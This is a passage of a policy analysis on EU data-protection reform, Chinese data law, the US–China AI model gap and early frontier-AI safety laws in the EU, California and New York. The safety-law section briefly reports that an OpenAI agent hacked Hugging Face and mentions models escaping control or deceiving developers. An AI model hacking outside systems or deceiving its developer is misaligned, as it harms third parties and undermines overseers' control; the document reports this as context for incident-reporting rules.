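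Meta probably lost more from missing conversations with Meta AI than from missing the posts, because conversations show what people want from a chatbot. Meta AI reached the EU only in March 2025, as a text-only assistant, well over a year after its American launch. Meta linked the delay to the pause, so it may have missed many months of European conversations that it could have asked to use.

Europeans also lost access to some models. From September 2024, Meta's licences for Llama models that understand images excluded companies based in the EU. Every Llama 4 model understands images, so the exclusion covered that whole family. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, but Google, Mistral and Alibaba let Europeans download such models, so the law evidently didn't forbid releasing them. Withholding the models was Meta's decision, and it also helped Meta's campaign for looser rules. The available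 alternatives softened the loss for Europeans.

### The Digital Omnibus

Meta was able to resume training without any change in the law, but the European Commission still proposed one. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. One part, which postponed some duties under the AI Act, took effect in July 2026. The part that amends the GDPR is still under negotiation.

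The Commission's Article 88c would amend the GDPR to say that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A companion clause would make an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets unintentionally. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might not count as personal for a company that couldn't identify anyone from it, even if someone else could.

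The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, first cut most of this. It dropped the new definition in February 2026, and in April its draft explicitly rejected Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This was stricter than the data-protection authorities had asked for. They had supported the clause on condition that it came with safeguards, according to a fuller copy of the Agence Europe (2026) report. Only a mention in a recital remained. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which courts use to interpret it but which aren't binding.

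Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and brought the article back. Ambassadors failed to agree on 7 October but agreed on a 179-page text on 21 October (Rijo 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen 2026) gives the most detailed account of the AI clauses. The table shows the main differences between the agreed text and the Commission's proposal.

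| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest as a ground for AI | Yes, in Article 88c | Yes, in Article 88bis |
| Right to object | Unconditional | The existing right in Article 21, whatever the legal ground |
| Sensitive data in training sets | Allowed if unintended, with safeguards | Allowed if incidental; the company must delete what it finds or, if it can't, keep it out of the model's answers |
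| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, but with a new article on pseudonymised data |
| Cookie consent | Websites must respect a choice made once in the browser | No such duty, but more cookies need no consent |

The Council's text is more cautious than the Commission's about the definition of personal data, but its right to object is weaker. Marta could refuse without giving a reason under the Commission's version, whereas under Article 21 she has to explain why her situation is special, unless the company chooses not to require this, as the Board recommends.

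The article on pseudonymised data could matter more for some AI developers than the clause about AI. Suppose a hospital replaces patients' names with codes, keeps the key and gives the file to a company that trains diagnostic models. If the company can't work out who the patients are, the file isn't personal data for that company, and most of the GDPR's duties don't apply to it. If it passes the file to an insurer that can identify the patients, the GDPR applies again. A contractor that processes the file on the hospital's behalf stays under the GDPR throughout. Regulators would have to explain how thoroughly identities must be concealed. The article wouldn't help Meta much, since Meta knows who its users are, but it could help with the problems that medical researchers report.

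### Where the text stands

The proposed changes are not yet law. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament must adopt its own position before the two can negotiate a final text with the Commission, and Rudl expected that in February 2027.

That date now looks optimistic. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that the two members of Parliament leading the work disagree about its purpose. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it can make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative from the European People's Party (EPP), wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. They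 had more than 1,500 amendments from other members to get through. In early December 2026, Parliament paused its negotiations after a split within the EPP, its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, published by Svenskt Näringsliv, the main Swedish employers' federation.

### Legal certainty and competitiveness

The case for the change is that companies can't plan around a test whose result they learn only from a regulator or a court. Meta had talked to its regulator before announcing its plan and was still delayed 11 months. A smaller company couldn't afford a dispute like that and might never start such a project. When the AI clause was still only a recital, the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) warned that national regulators could interpret it differently, and asked for a binding article. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, makes a similar complaint in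 *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), and adds that the drafts gave the European Data Protection Board more influence.

Article 88bis would provide less certainty than its supporters suggest. The Board and the Cologne court have already accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training. The difficult parts are necessity and balance, and Cornelißen points out that the balancing test would remain, because it is part of the legal ground to which the new article refers. A developer would still have to work out whether it needs everyone's posts and whether its safeguards are good enough. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* cites Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, who thinks the Commission's AI proposals would create more problems than they solve. The exception for sensitive data would probably add more certainty, because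 developers now rely on contestable readings like the Cologne court's.

The competitiveness argument is weaker. According to Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission says the whole package would save €5 billion by 2029. Even if all of that came from the GDPR and arrived in a single year, it would be little more than a quarter of the €18.1 billion a year that the cloud study estimated the law costs three industries. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association that welcomes the package, calls it "largely an administrative clean-up" in *Digital omnibus* (2026). Turki's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. Even Germany, which wants looser rules, had asked for one.

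The best-supported harm is to small firms. The evidence on start-ups and company accounts suggests that the GDPR hurts them mostly through fixed costs, which Article 88bis would hardly change. Germany proposed a more direct remedy, fully exempting certain companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR if their use of data carries little risk. Observers told Ströbele Romero that this was unrealistic, and some of Germany's allies didn't support it. The Council settled for asking the Commission to report on whether the law's duties are proportionate for smaller companies.

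### Rights given up for an unproven gain

Two days after the Council's decision, noyb called it a "digital expropriation" of Europeans in its statement *AI* (2026). It argues that AI companies' interests would now automatically come before people's rights, even for people who were never customers and for posts that are decades old. It considers the safeguards the Council added empty because they only refer to duties that already apply.

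noyb is probably right about the safeguards, but its claim that companies could use personal data "with virtually no restrictions" goes too far, given that the balance remains. It also says that Germany supported the text, when Germany voted against the Council's position, although for other reasons, such as weak protection of trade secrets. A more careful version of the objection comes from the digital-rights network EDRi. In EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, the worry is that the clause creates a presumption that reusing data on a large scale is acceptable. That seems right. Once a law names AI training as a legitimate interest, a judge will be more reluctant to find that a particular company's training fails the test, even if the test itself hasn't changed.

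Some governments objected on principle. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies, according to Ströbele Romero. Under the plan, a bank that scores borrowers with an old-fashioned formula would have to argue for its legitimate interest, while the law would already recognise the interest of a bank that used AI. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data.

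noyb also predicts that the gain would go mostly to large American companies, since few European firms have as much data or money. This is convincing for posts and chat records, which only the platform that holds them can use freely. It is less convincing for the open web, where a start-up in Lyon would benefit from the same permission as Google and has fewer lawyers to manage without it. Salla seems to share part of the concern, since she wants the EU to use its data as a bargaining chip in trade talks, so that American companies at least pay for it.

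Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar at George Washington University, writes on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, that it is "magical thinking" to expect that cutting back the GDPR will produce European AI. He blames the same deeper problems that Bradford does, and he expects deregulation to reduce innovation in privacy-protecting technology. Berjon similarly argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that businesses invest more where rules are dependable.

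The evidence supports Solove's main point better than his prediction about innovation. The GDPR's push towards data-saving patents was small, so undoing it would probably do little harm. Europe's gain in AI capability also looks small. Developers already train on Europeans' data under legitimate interest, so the amendment would mostly reduce their legal risk and add little to their data. The lower risk could matter to a European start-up deciding whether to build a model at all, but it gives little reason to expect Europe's best models to catch up with America's. The amendment would also make it harder for people whose posts are already in the training data to get them out.

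## China: strict rules for companies, wide data access for the state

Chinese companies must obey data laws that are in some ways stricter than the GDPR, while the Chinese state has broad exemptions and an enormous amount of data of its own. This distinction matters because people who want looser data rules in Europe often name China as the country that gains from weak privacy. Draghi's report makes a version of this argument when it contrasts Europe with a China that can pool data through central institutions.

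### What Chinese companies must obey

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. Its definitions resemble the GDPR's, and according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, it grants similar rights, such as the right to see and delete one's data. Serious violations can cost a company up to 5% of its yearly revenue, compared with 4% under the GDPR.

The Chinese law doesn't accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for using personal data, so Meta couldn't have defended its training plan there as it did in Ireland. But the law lets companies make reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public, unless the person refuses or the use would seriously affect them. A Chinese developer may therefore find it easier than Meta did to train on public posts, because it doesn't have to weigh its interest against other people's rights. It will usually need consent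 to train on private messages.

China limits the transfer of data abroad more tightly than Europe does, because its government treats data as a matter of national security as well as privacy. The Diplomat (2021) explained that companies holding a lot of personal information, or information on critical infrastructure, must keep the data in China unless a government security assessment clears the transfer. This is a serious burden for a multinational, but it hardly affects a laboratory that trains its models in China on data collected there.

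The Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, are the rules that apply most directly to AI development. Developers must train on data from lawful sources and have consent or another legal ground for using any personal data. Their systems must not produce banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. If a service offered to the public could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator.

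Under a 2024 technical standard, for example, developers should check a source before collecting data from it and reject the whole source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. If a developer samples 1,000 posts from a forum and finds 60 that break the rules, it should reject the entire forum, including the 940 acceptable posts. Before release, the developer should also test the model on at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.

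Chinese companies can train chatbots on lawful sources without getting those sources approved in advance, so Bruegel overstates these rules when it writes that companies must use only government-approved information. The Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train and test a model before registering anything.

### What the laws did to Chinese firms

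There is far less evidence on the 2021 law than on the GDPR. The closest study, by Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou, covers the Cybersecurity Law, which China adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in 2017. It used difference-in-differences to compare venture capital deals in China's internet and software industries with deals in other industries. The number of internet and software deals fell by more than 8% after China adopted the law and by more than 11% after it took effect, while the number in other industries changed little.

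These falls are smaller than the 26.1% that Jia and colleagues first estimated for the EU, but the methods differ too much for a close comparison. The Cybersecurity Law also covers network security, so the estimate may include effects of more than privacy rules. Anything else that put investors off internet companies in 2017 would also distort it. Still, the result suggests that Chinese data law costs companies something.

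The effect of the 2021 law would be harder to measure because the government was also running a campaign against its largest internet platforms that year, including a record antitrust fine for Alibaba. An investor who avoided Chinese internet companies in late 2021 could have been reacting to the law or the campaign.

### Police cameras and face recognition

The 2021 law also applies to government bodies, but they don't have to tell people about the use of their data if doing so would interfere with official duties. Former premier Li Keqiang said that government agencies controlled 80% of the data in China.

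*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies how some of this data reaches private companies. Chinese police forces film the streets and hire face-recognition firms to analyse the footage. In 2018, one police department in Heilongjiang signed a contract for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm might use such footage to improve its algorithms and then sell a different product, such as software that tracks shoppers through a store.

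Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with the official register of new software. They then compared two groups of firms that had won police contracts. Firms in one group got their first police contract from a prefecture (an administrative area around a city) with many surveillance cameras per resident, and firms in the other got theirs from a prefecture with few. Comparing winners with losers wouldn't have isolated the effect of data, because a police contract also brings money, reputation and political contacts.

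Over three years, the firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the firms with data-poor ones, with a margin of error from about 0.8 to 2.9. The difference equals 20.2% of the number they had typically released before the contract. The firms with data-rich contracts also produced 2.9 more products for government use.

Firms with data-poor contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products than before, after allowing for the general trend. Firms with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 more, so roughly a quarter of their increase came from the extra data.

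The two groups had followed similar trends before their first contract. The result also holds when the researchers exclude contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, exclude contracts from a firm's home province, or control for contract size and local wealth. Firms bid lower for the data-rich contracts, which suggests that they valued something besides the fee.

The researchers counted cameras, but didn't observe how much footage each firm received or kept. Their software sorted products into commercial and government ones with a median accuracy of only 72%, although the estimate held when they used only the products classified with the highest confidence. They also counted products without measuring how accurately the products recognised faces. Still, the comparison is careful and provides convincing evidence that government data helped China's surveillance industry.

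### Why language models are different

The result depends on the state having data that companies can't get elsewhere, such as street camera footage that shows the same faces repeatedly from different angles. This condition doesn't hold for language models, because they learn mostly from text that anyone can collect from the web, and police footage doesn't help them write code.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could work with health records and satellite data, which governments also hold in large quantities. This is plausible for medical AI, where the comparison is more worrying for Europe given the trouble its medical researchers report. However, the study gives little support to Draghi's picture of central pooling, because the firms got their data from local police forces, one contract at a time.

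The 2021 law may also have closed this route. Under it, images from cameras in public places may be used only for public security, unless the person separately consents to another use. A firm that trained its shop software on police footage in 2016 might break the law by doing so now. It is unclear whether regulators would treat an algorithm trained on the footage the same way as the footage itself.

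### How far behind China's best models are

Estimates put Chinese language models two to nine months behind. Bruegel published the two-month estimate in March 2026 without naming a method. If weak privacy protection gave China a large advantage in language models, its models should be ahead, or at least catching up for reasons related to personal data.

The gap between Chinese and American AI is usually measured by how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is today. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's American level, and it may be longer. Estimates also depend on when models are released. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one from January, the gap is five months. If no better Chinese model appears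 by December, the gap becomes eleven months, even if Chinese researchers never slowed down.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published the most detailed method. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on nine sets of tasks that it had chosen before seeing any results. CAISI then borrowed a technique for scoring exams called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

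p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, which lets it compare models that didn't all take the same tests. It reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

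| Tasks solved, % | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (unpublished test) | 78 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly unpublished test) | 79 | 46 |
| Fixing bugs in public software projects | 81 | 74 |
| Olympiad-level science problems | 79 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (three tests) | 96–100 | 96–97 |

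The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was only about two months behind. Many of those tests are public, so DeepSeek may have trained for them, deliberately or not. On the easier tests in the table, both models score so high that a real difference in ability hardly shows. CAISI is an American agency, so it has a stake in the result, but choosing its tests in advance is a good safeguard.

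Other estimates mostly fall between these two. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the best Chinese model of June 2026 was about as capable as one OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, a September report by Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) four months behind.

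Some widely quoted percentages make the gap look smaller. Business Today (2026) reports that, according to Stanford's AI Index, the gap has "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7% in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, put the gap at about 3% in October.

A percentage gap means little on a scale with no natural zero, such as ratings based on people's votes for the better of two answers. Ratings of 1,500 and 1,460 are 2.7% apart, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the models. The meaningful figure is the 40-point difference, which on the usual chess-style scale means that people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time.

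User votes and difficult tests can also give different results for the same model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking of Arena, a site that collects such votes. Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that in the same month it scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, on which top American models averaged 76.2%.

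Four to eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap in mid-2026, and Bruegel's estimate of two months looks too low. The gap may have widened since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months.

### What explains the remaining distance

Ahmed blames the lag on American export controls on chips, Chinese chips that are still maturing, and a crackdown on *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chips are the most convincing explanation. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and attributes the American lead in it partly to export controls. Anthropic's view should be discounted somewhat because it competes with Chinese developers and wants tight controls. But analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence also say that American laboratories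 rely on plentiful chips, while Chinese ones take a leaner approach that may reduce performance somewhat, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

Money matters too, because American private investors have put about four times as much into AI as Chinese ones. But export controls limit what Chinese money can buy. Talent is harder to measure, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much of the lag it explains. Part of the lag may also come from different priorities. Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence.

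Distillation shortens the lag between Chinese and American models. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts thought this wasn't the only reason for the companies' progress (Osmonbekov 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer 2026) separates what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from America through distillation, smuggled chips and other routes. The distinction matters for forecasting what would happen if American companies slowed down.

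Data rules probably explain very little of the gap. DeepSeek V4 was furthest behind in hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles, and personal data is nearly useless for all three. Competition mathematics, where Chinese models have almost caught up, doesn't need personal data either, which counts against the idea that weak privacy protection helps China. Content controls may make Chinese chatbots worse at discussing politics, but these tests don't measure that.

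### Did the rules bind?

Bruegel uses China to argue that regulation matters less than Europe's deregulators think. Chinese companies face complex rules, and the government creates uncertainty by repeatedly adding decrees on new problems such as deepfakes, yet the industry is thriving and catching up. Bruegel thinks access to finance and energy costs can matter more than regulation, and notes that industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in the EU as in China in 2024.

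The other reading is that the rules looked strict, but regulators applied them selectively and didn't restrict the companies that mattered. China does enforce its data laws. *Law and Practice of Personal Data Protection in the Digital World* (Wang, 2025) describes how regulators shifted their focus from network infrastructure to cybersecurity and personal data. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). But the case concerned customers' and drivers' records, not AI training, and came after Didi listed its shares in New York. A government that wants its AI industry to succeed has little reason to inspect training data as closely as Europe's regulators inspected Meta's.

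The second reading is more convincing for training data. If regulators rarely check what goes into a model, China's progress doesn't show how much a strictly enforced privacy law would slow AI. That also weakens Bruegel's argument, at least as a defence of the GDPR.

The first reading is more convincing for the rules on release. Chinese companies can't easily ignore registration, because the regulator can see whether a public chatbot is on its list. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and China's best models stayed within months of America's while their developers met this requirement. Registration is also closer to a safety rule than anything in the GDPR, because the company must test its system before the public can use it. But checking 1,000 answers for banned content costs little compared with training a model, and testing whether a model could help someone build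 a weapon takes much more work.

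## The first safety laws for advanced AI models

China makes companies test chatbots for banned content before the public can use them. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that instead address the risk that an advanced model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, or could escape its developer's control. People who cite the GDPR as a warning usually have laws like these in mind, so what developers do under them should be better evidence than data on cookies or cloud spending. There is little of this evidence yet because the first of these duties took effect in August 2025.

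### The EU's duties

The AI Act sets its thresholds in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, and the model's developer must also assess and reduce the danger of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear incidents as examples.

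The Act gives few details on how to do this. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to prove in some other way that it complies. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk, which requires a developer to do the following.

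1. Write a safety framework that sets tiers of danger for each major risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and send it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.
2. Test the model with methods that are at least state of the art, and estimate how likely and how severe each kind of harm is.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something.
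4. If they aren't, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead.
5. Give the AI Office a report that justifies the decision by the time the model goes on sale.

Suppose a developer's framework has a tier for models that could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and the developer's new model reaches that tier. The developer might block dangerous biology questions, give full access only to vetted laboratories, and pay outsiders to try to bypass the block. If they succeed easily, the developer has to delay the release.

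This is the strictest rule in the three laws, and it covers development and use inside the company as well as release. But developers write their own definition of acceptable risk. They have to justify it to the AI Office, which could reject it, but they don't need its permission to release a model. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version.

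Developers must also report serious incidents. They have two days if a model helped cause a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

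It is doubtful that the AI Office can use these powers well. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100, assuming that only five to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received requests (Global Relay, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*).

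### California's second attempt

California's first bill, SB 1047, was much tougher than the law the state has now. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) compares the two. SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety protocols before training began, be able to shut a model down completely, and undergo yearly outside audits. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were put to risky uses, and that it might curtail innovation.

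Newsom then commissioned a report from academics, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, which follows some of its recommendations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The threshold is still 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and about every three months they must send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

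"Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law sets no standard for safety and only requires developers to explain, in the committee's words, "whether and how" they manage these risks.

California's duty to report incidents is much narrower than the EU's. Days before EU enforcement began, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Stan. The EU's Code requires developers to report a serious breach like this within five days. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but most categories of reportable incident require that someone was hurt or the damage was catastrophic. A hack that injured nobody and cost less than $1 billion would probably not count, unless the model had also deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more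 likely.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first offence and 30% for later ones. For Google's Gemini Ultra, which used an estimated $191 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $19 million for a first offence and $57 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is about 0.5% of the model's computing cost. Penalising companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break.

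### New York and the fight over state laws

New York followed a similar path in a few months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would amend it, because she thought its duties lacked "adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The amended version, which she signed in March 2026, is close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended act uses the same $500 million threshold and cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

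New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident and must disclose their owners. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, whereas in California only the legislature can change the law's definitions. New York's law may therefore become stricter without another vote.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
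|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue, for developers of frontier models |
| Can a developer release a model it judges too dangerous? | No, under the Code | Yes, if its framework allows it | Yes, if its framework allows it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
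| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of revenue | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State in December 2026 | In force, enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The federal government has been trying to override the state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq reports. The order didn't repeal any state laws, and only Congress can replace them wholesale.

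Members of Congress have drafted several bills to regulate AI. A June 2026 House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading laboratories twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). This draft would also override state laws.

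Neither proposal would amount to deregulation. The House draft would introduce audits nationally, a measure legislators had removed from SB 53 to win over its opponents. A federal power to block models would go further than anything in California or New York. Congress passed neither draft before the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), expect the patchwork of state laws to survive but think a federal standard is now possible.

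### What opponents predicted and what developers did

While legislators were still drafting these laws, developers and investors predicted that they would slow AI development or drive companies away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The next month, more than 150 European executives signed an open letter warning that the Act could drive innovative companies abroad. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Code, saying the Code would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe.

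OpenAI stayed in Europe and signed the Code. In July 2026 it published an account of how its safety work fits the Code's requirements, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and turned down the duties on copyright and transparency, which is notable because the argument against regulation is usually about safety rules. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

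No leading developer seems to have left California because of SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all still headquartered there. Musk moved two other companies, SpaceX and X, to Texas in 2024, but he blamed a state law on schools and gender identity, and he supported SB 1047. Moving would also do little to avoid SB 53, because its definitions depend on a developer's computing power use and revenue, not its location. To be sure of avoiding the law, a company would have to stop doing business in California, which would be a much bigger loss than moving an office.

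It is harder to say whether safety rules delayed releases in the EU. The best measure is GovAI's finding that companies delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language-model releases in Europe, but press coverage of the study attributes this to data-protection rules. The best-known cases also predate the safety duties. Google's Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after its launch in the United States and Britain. Meta had excluded European companies from its image-reading models by September 2024, nearly a year before the AI Act's rules for these models applied. Meta may have been reacting to laws it expected, but it complained mostly about data protection.

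OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU duties began, and Europeans got it at the same time as everyone else. By July 2026 it had also released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, while both the EU duties and SB 53 applied to it. There is no obvious sign that the laws slowed OpenAI, but it is only one company, and nobody knows how quickly it would have moved without them.

The forecasts therefore look wrong so far, but most of them concerned stronger laws than the ones that passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill that OpenAI warned about, so its opponents can fairly say that their predictions were never tested. Legislators weakened SB 53 in about a dozen ways to answer its critics. Meta's warning about Europe was tested, because the Code still includes the rule that developers should not go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable, and the warning has little support so far.

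### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what these duties cost a frontier developer. The best-known figures for the AI Act come from a 2021 study for the Commission, which covered ordinary *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. It estimated that a company without a quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The initial cost would be 10–17% of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in €2 million a year. That is a serious burden, much like the fixed costs that hurt small firms under the GDPR.

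The calculation is very different for a frontier developer. Most of the work is testing and writing, so the number of staff needed gives a rough idea of the cost. The low estimate assumes that a law makes a company hire ten people at a full cost of $400,000 each a year. The high estimate assumes 100 people, as many as the Code's drafters wanted for the EU's whole safety unit. The table compares the yearly cost with the $191 million estimate for Gemini Ultra's computing power and with the lowest revenue at which California's main duties apply.

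| Extra staff | Yearly cost | Share of a $191 million training run | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4 million | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| 100 | $40 million | 21% | 8% |

The second row almost certainly overstates the cost the laws add, because the leading developers already had safety teams. It also compares a year of staff costs with the cost of a single training run, although developers also pay for many experiments, failed runs and salaries. For a company the size of Google, even $40 million is trivial. The low estimate is therefore probably closer to the true cost in California, and the EU's duties likely cost somewhat more because they require state-of-the-art tests and access for outside evaluators.

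Where a law sets its compute threshold matters more than the exact number of staff. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training and rents for about $2 an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, costs about $14 million.

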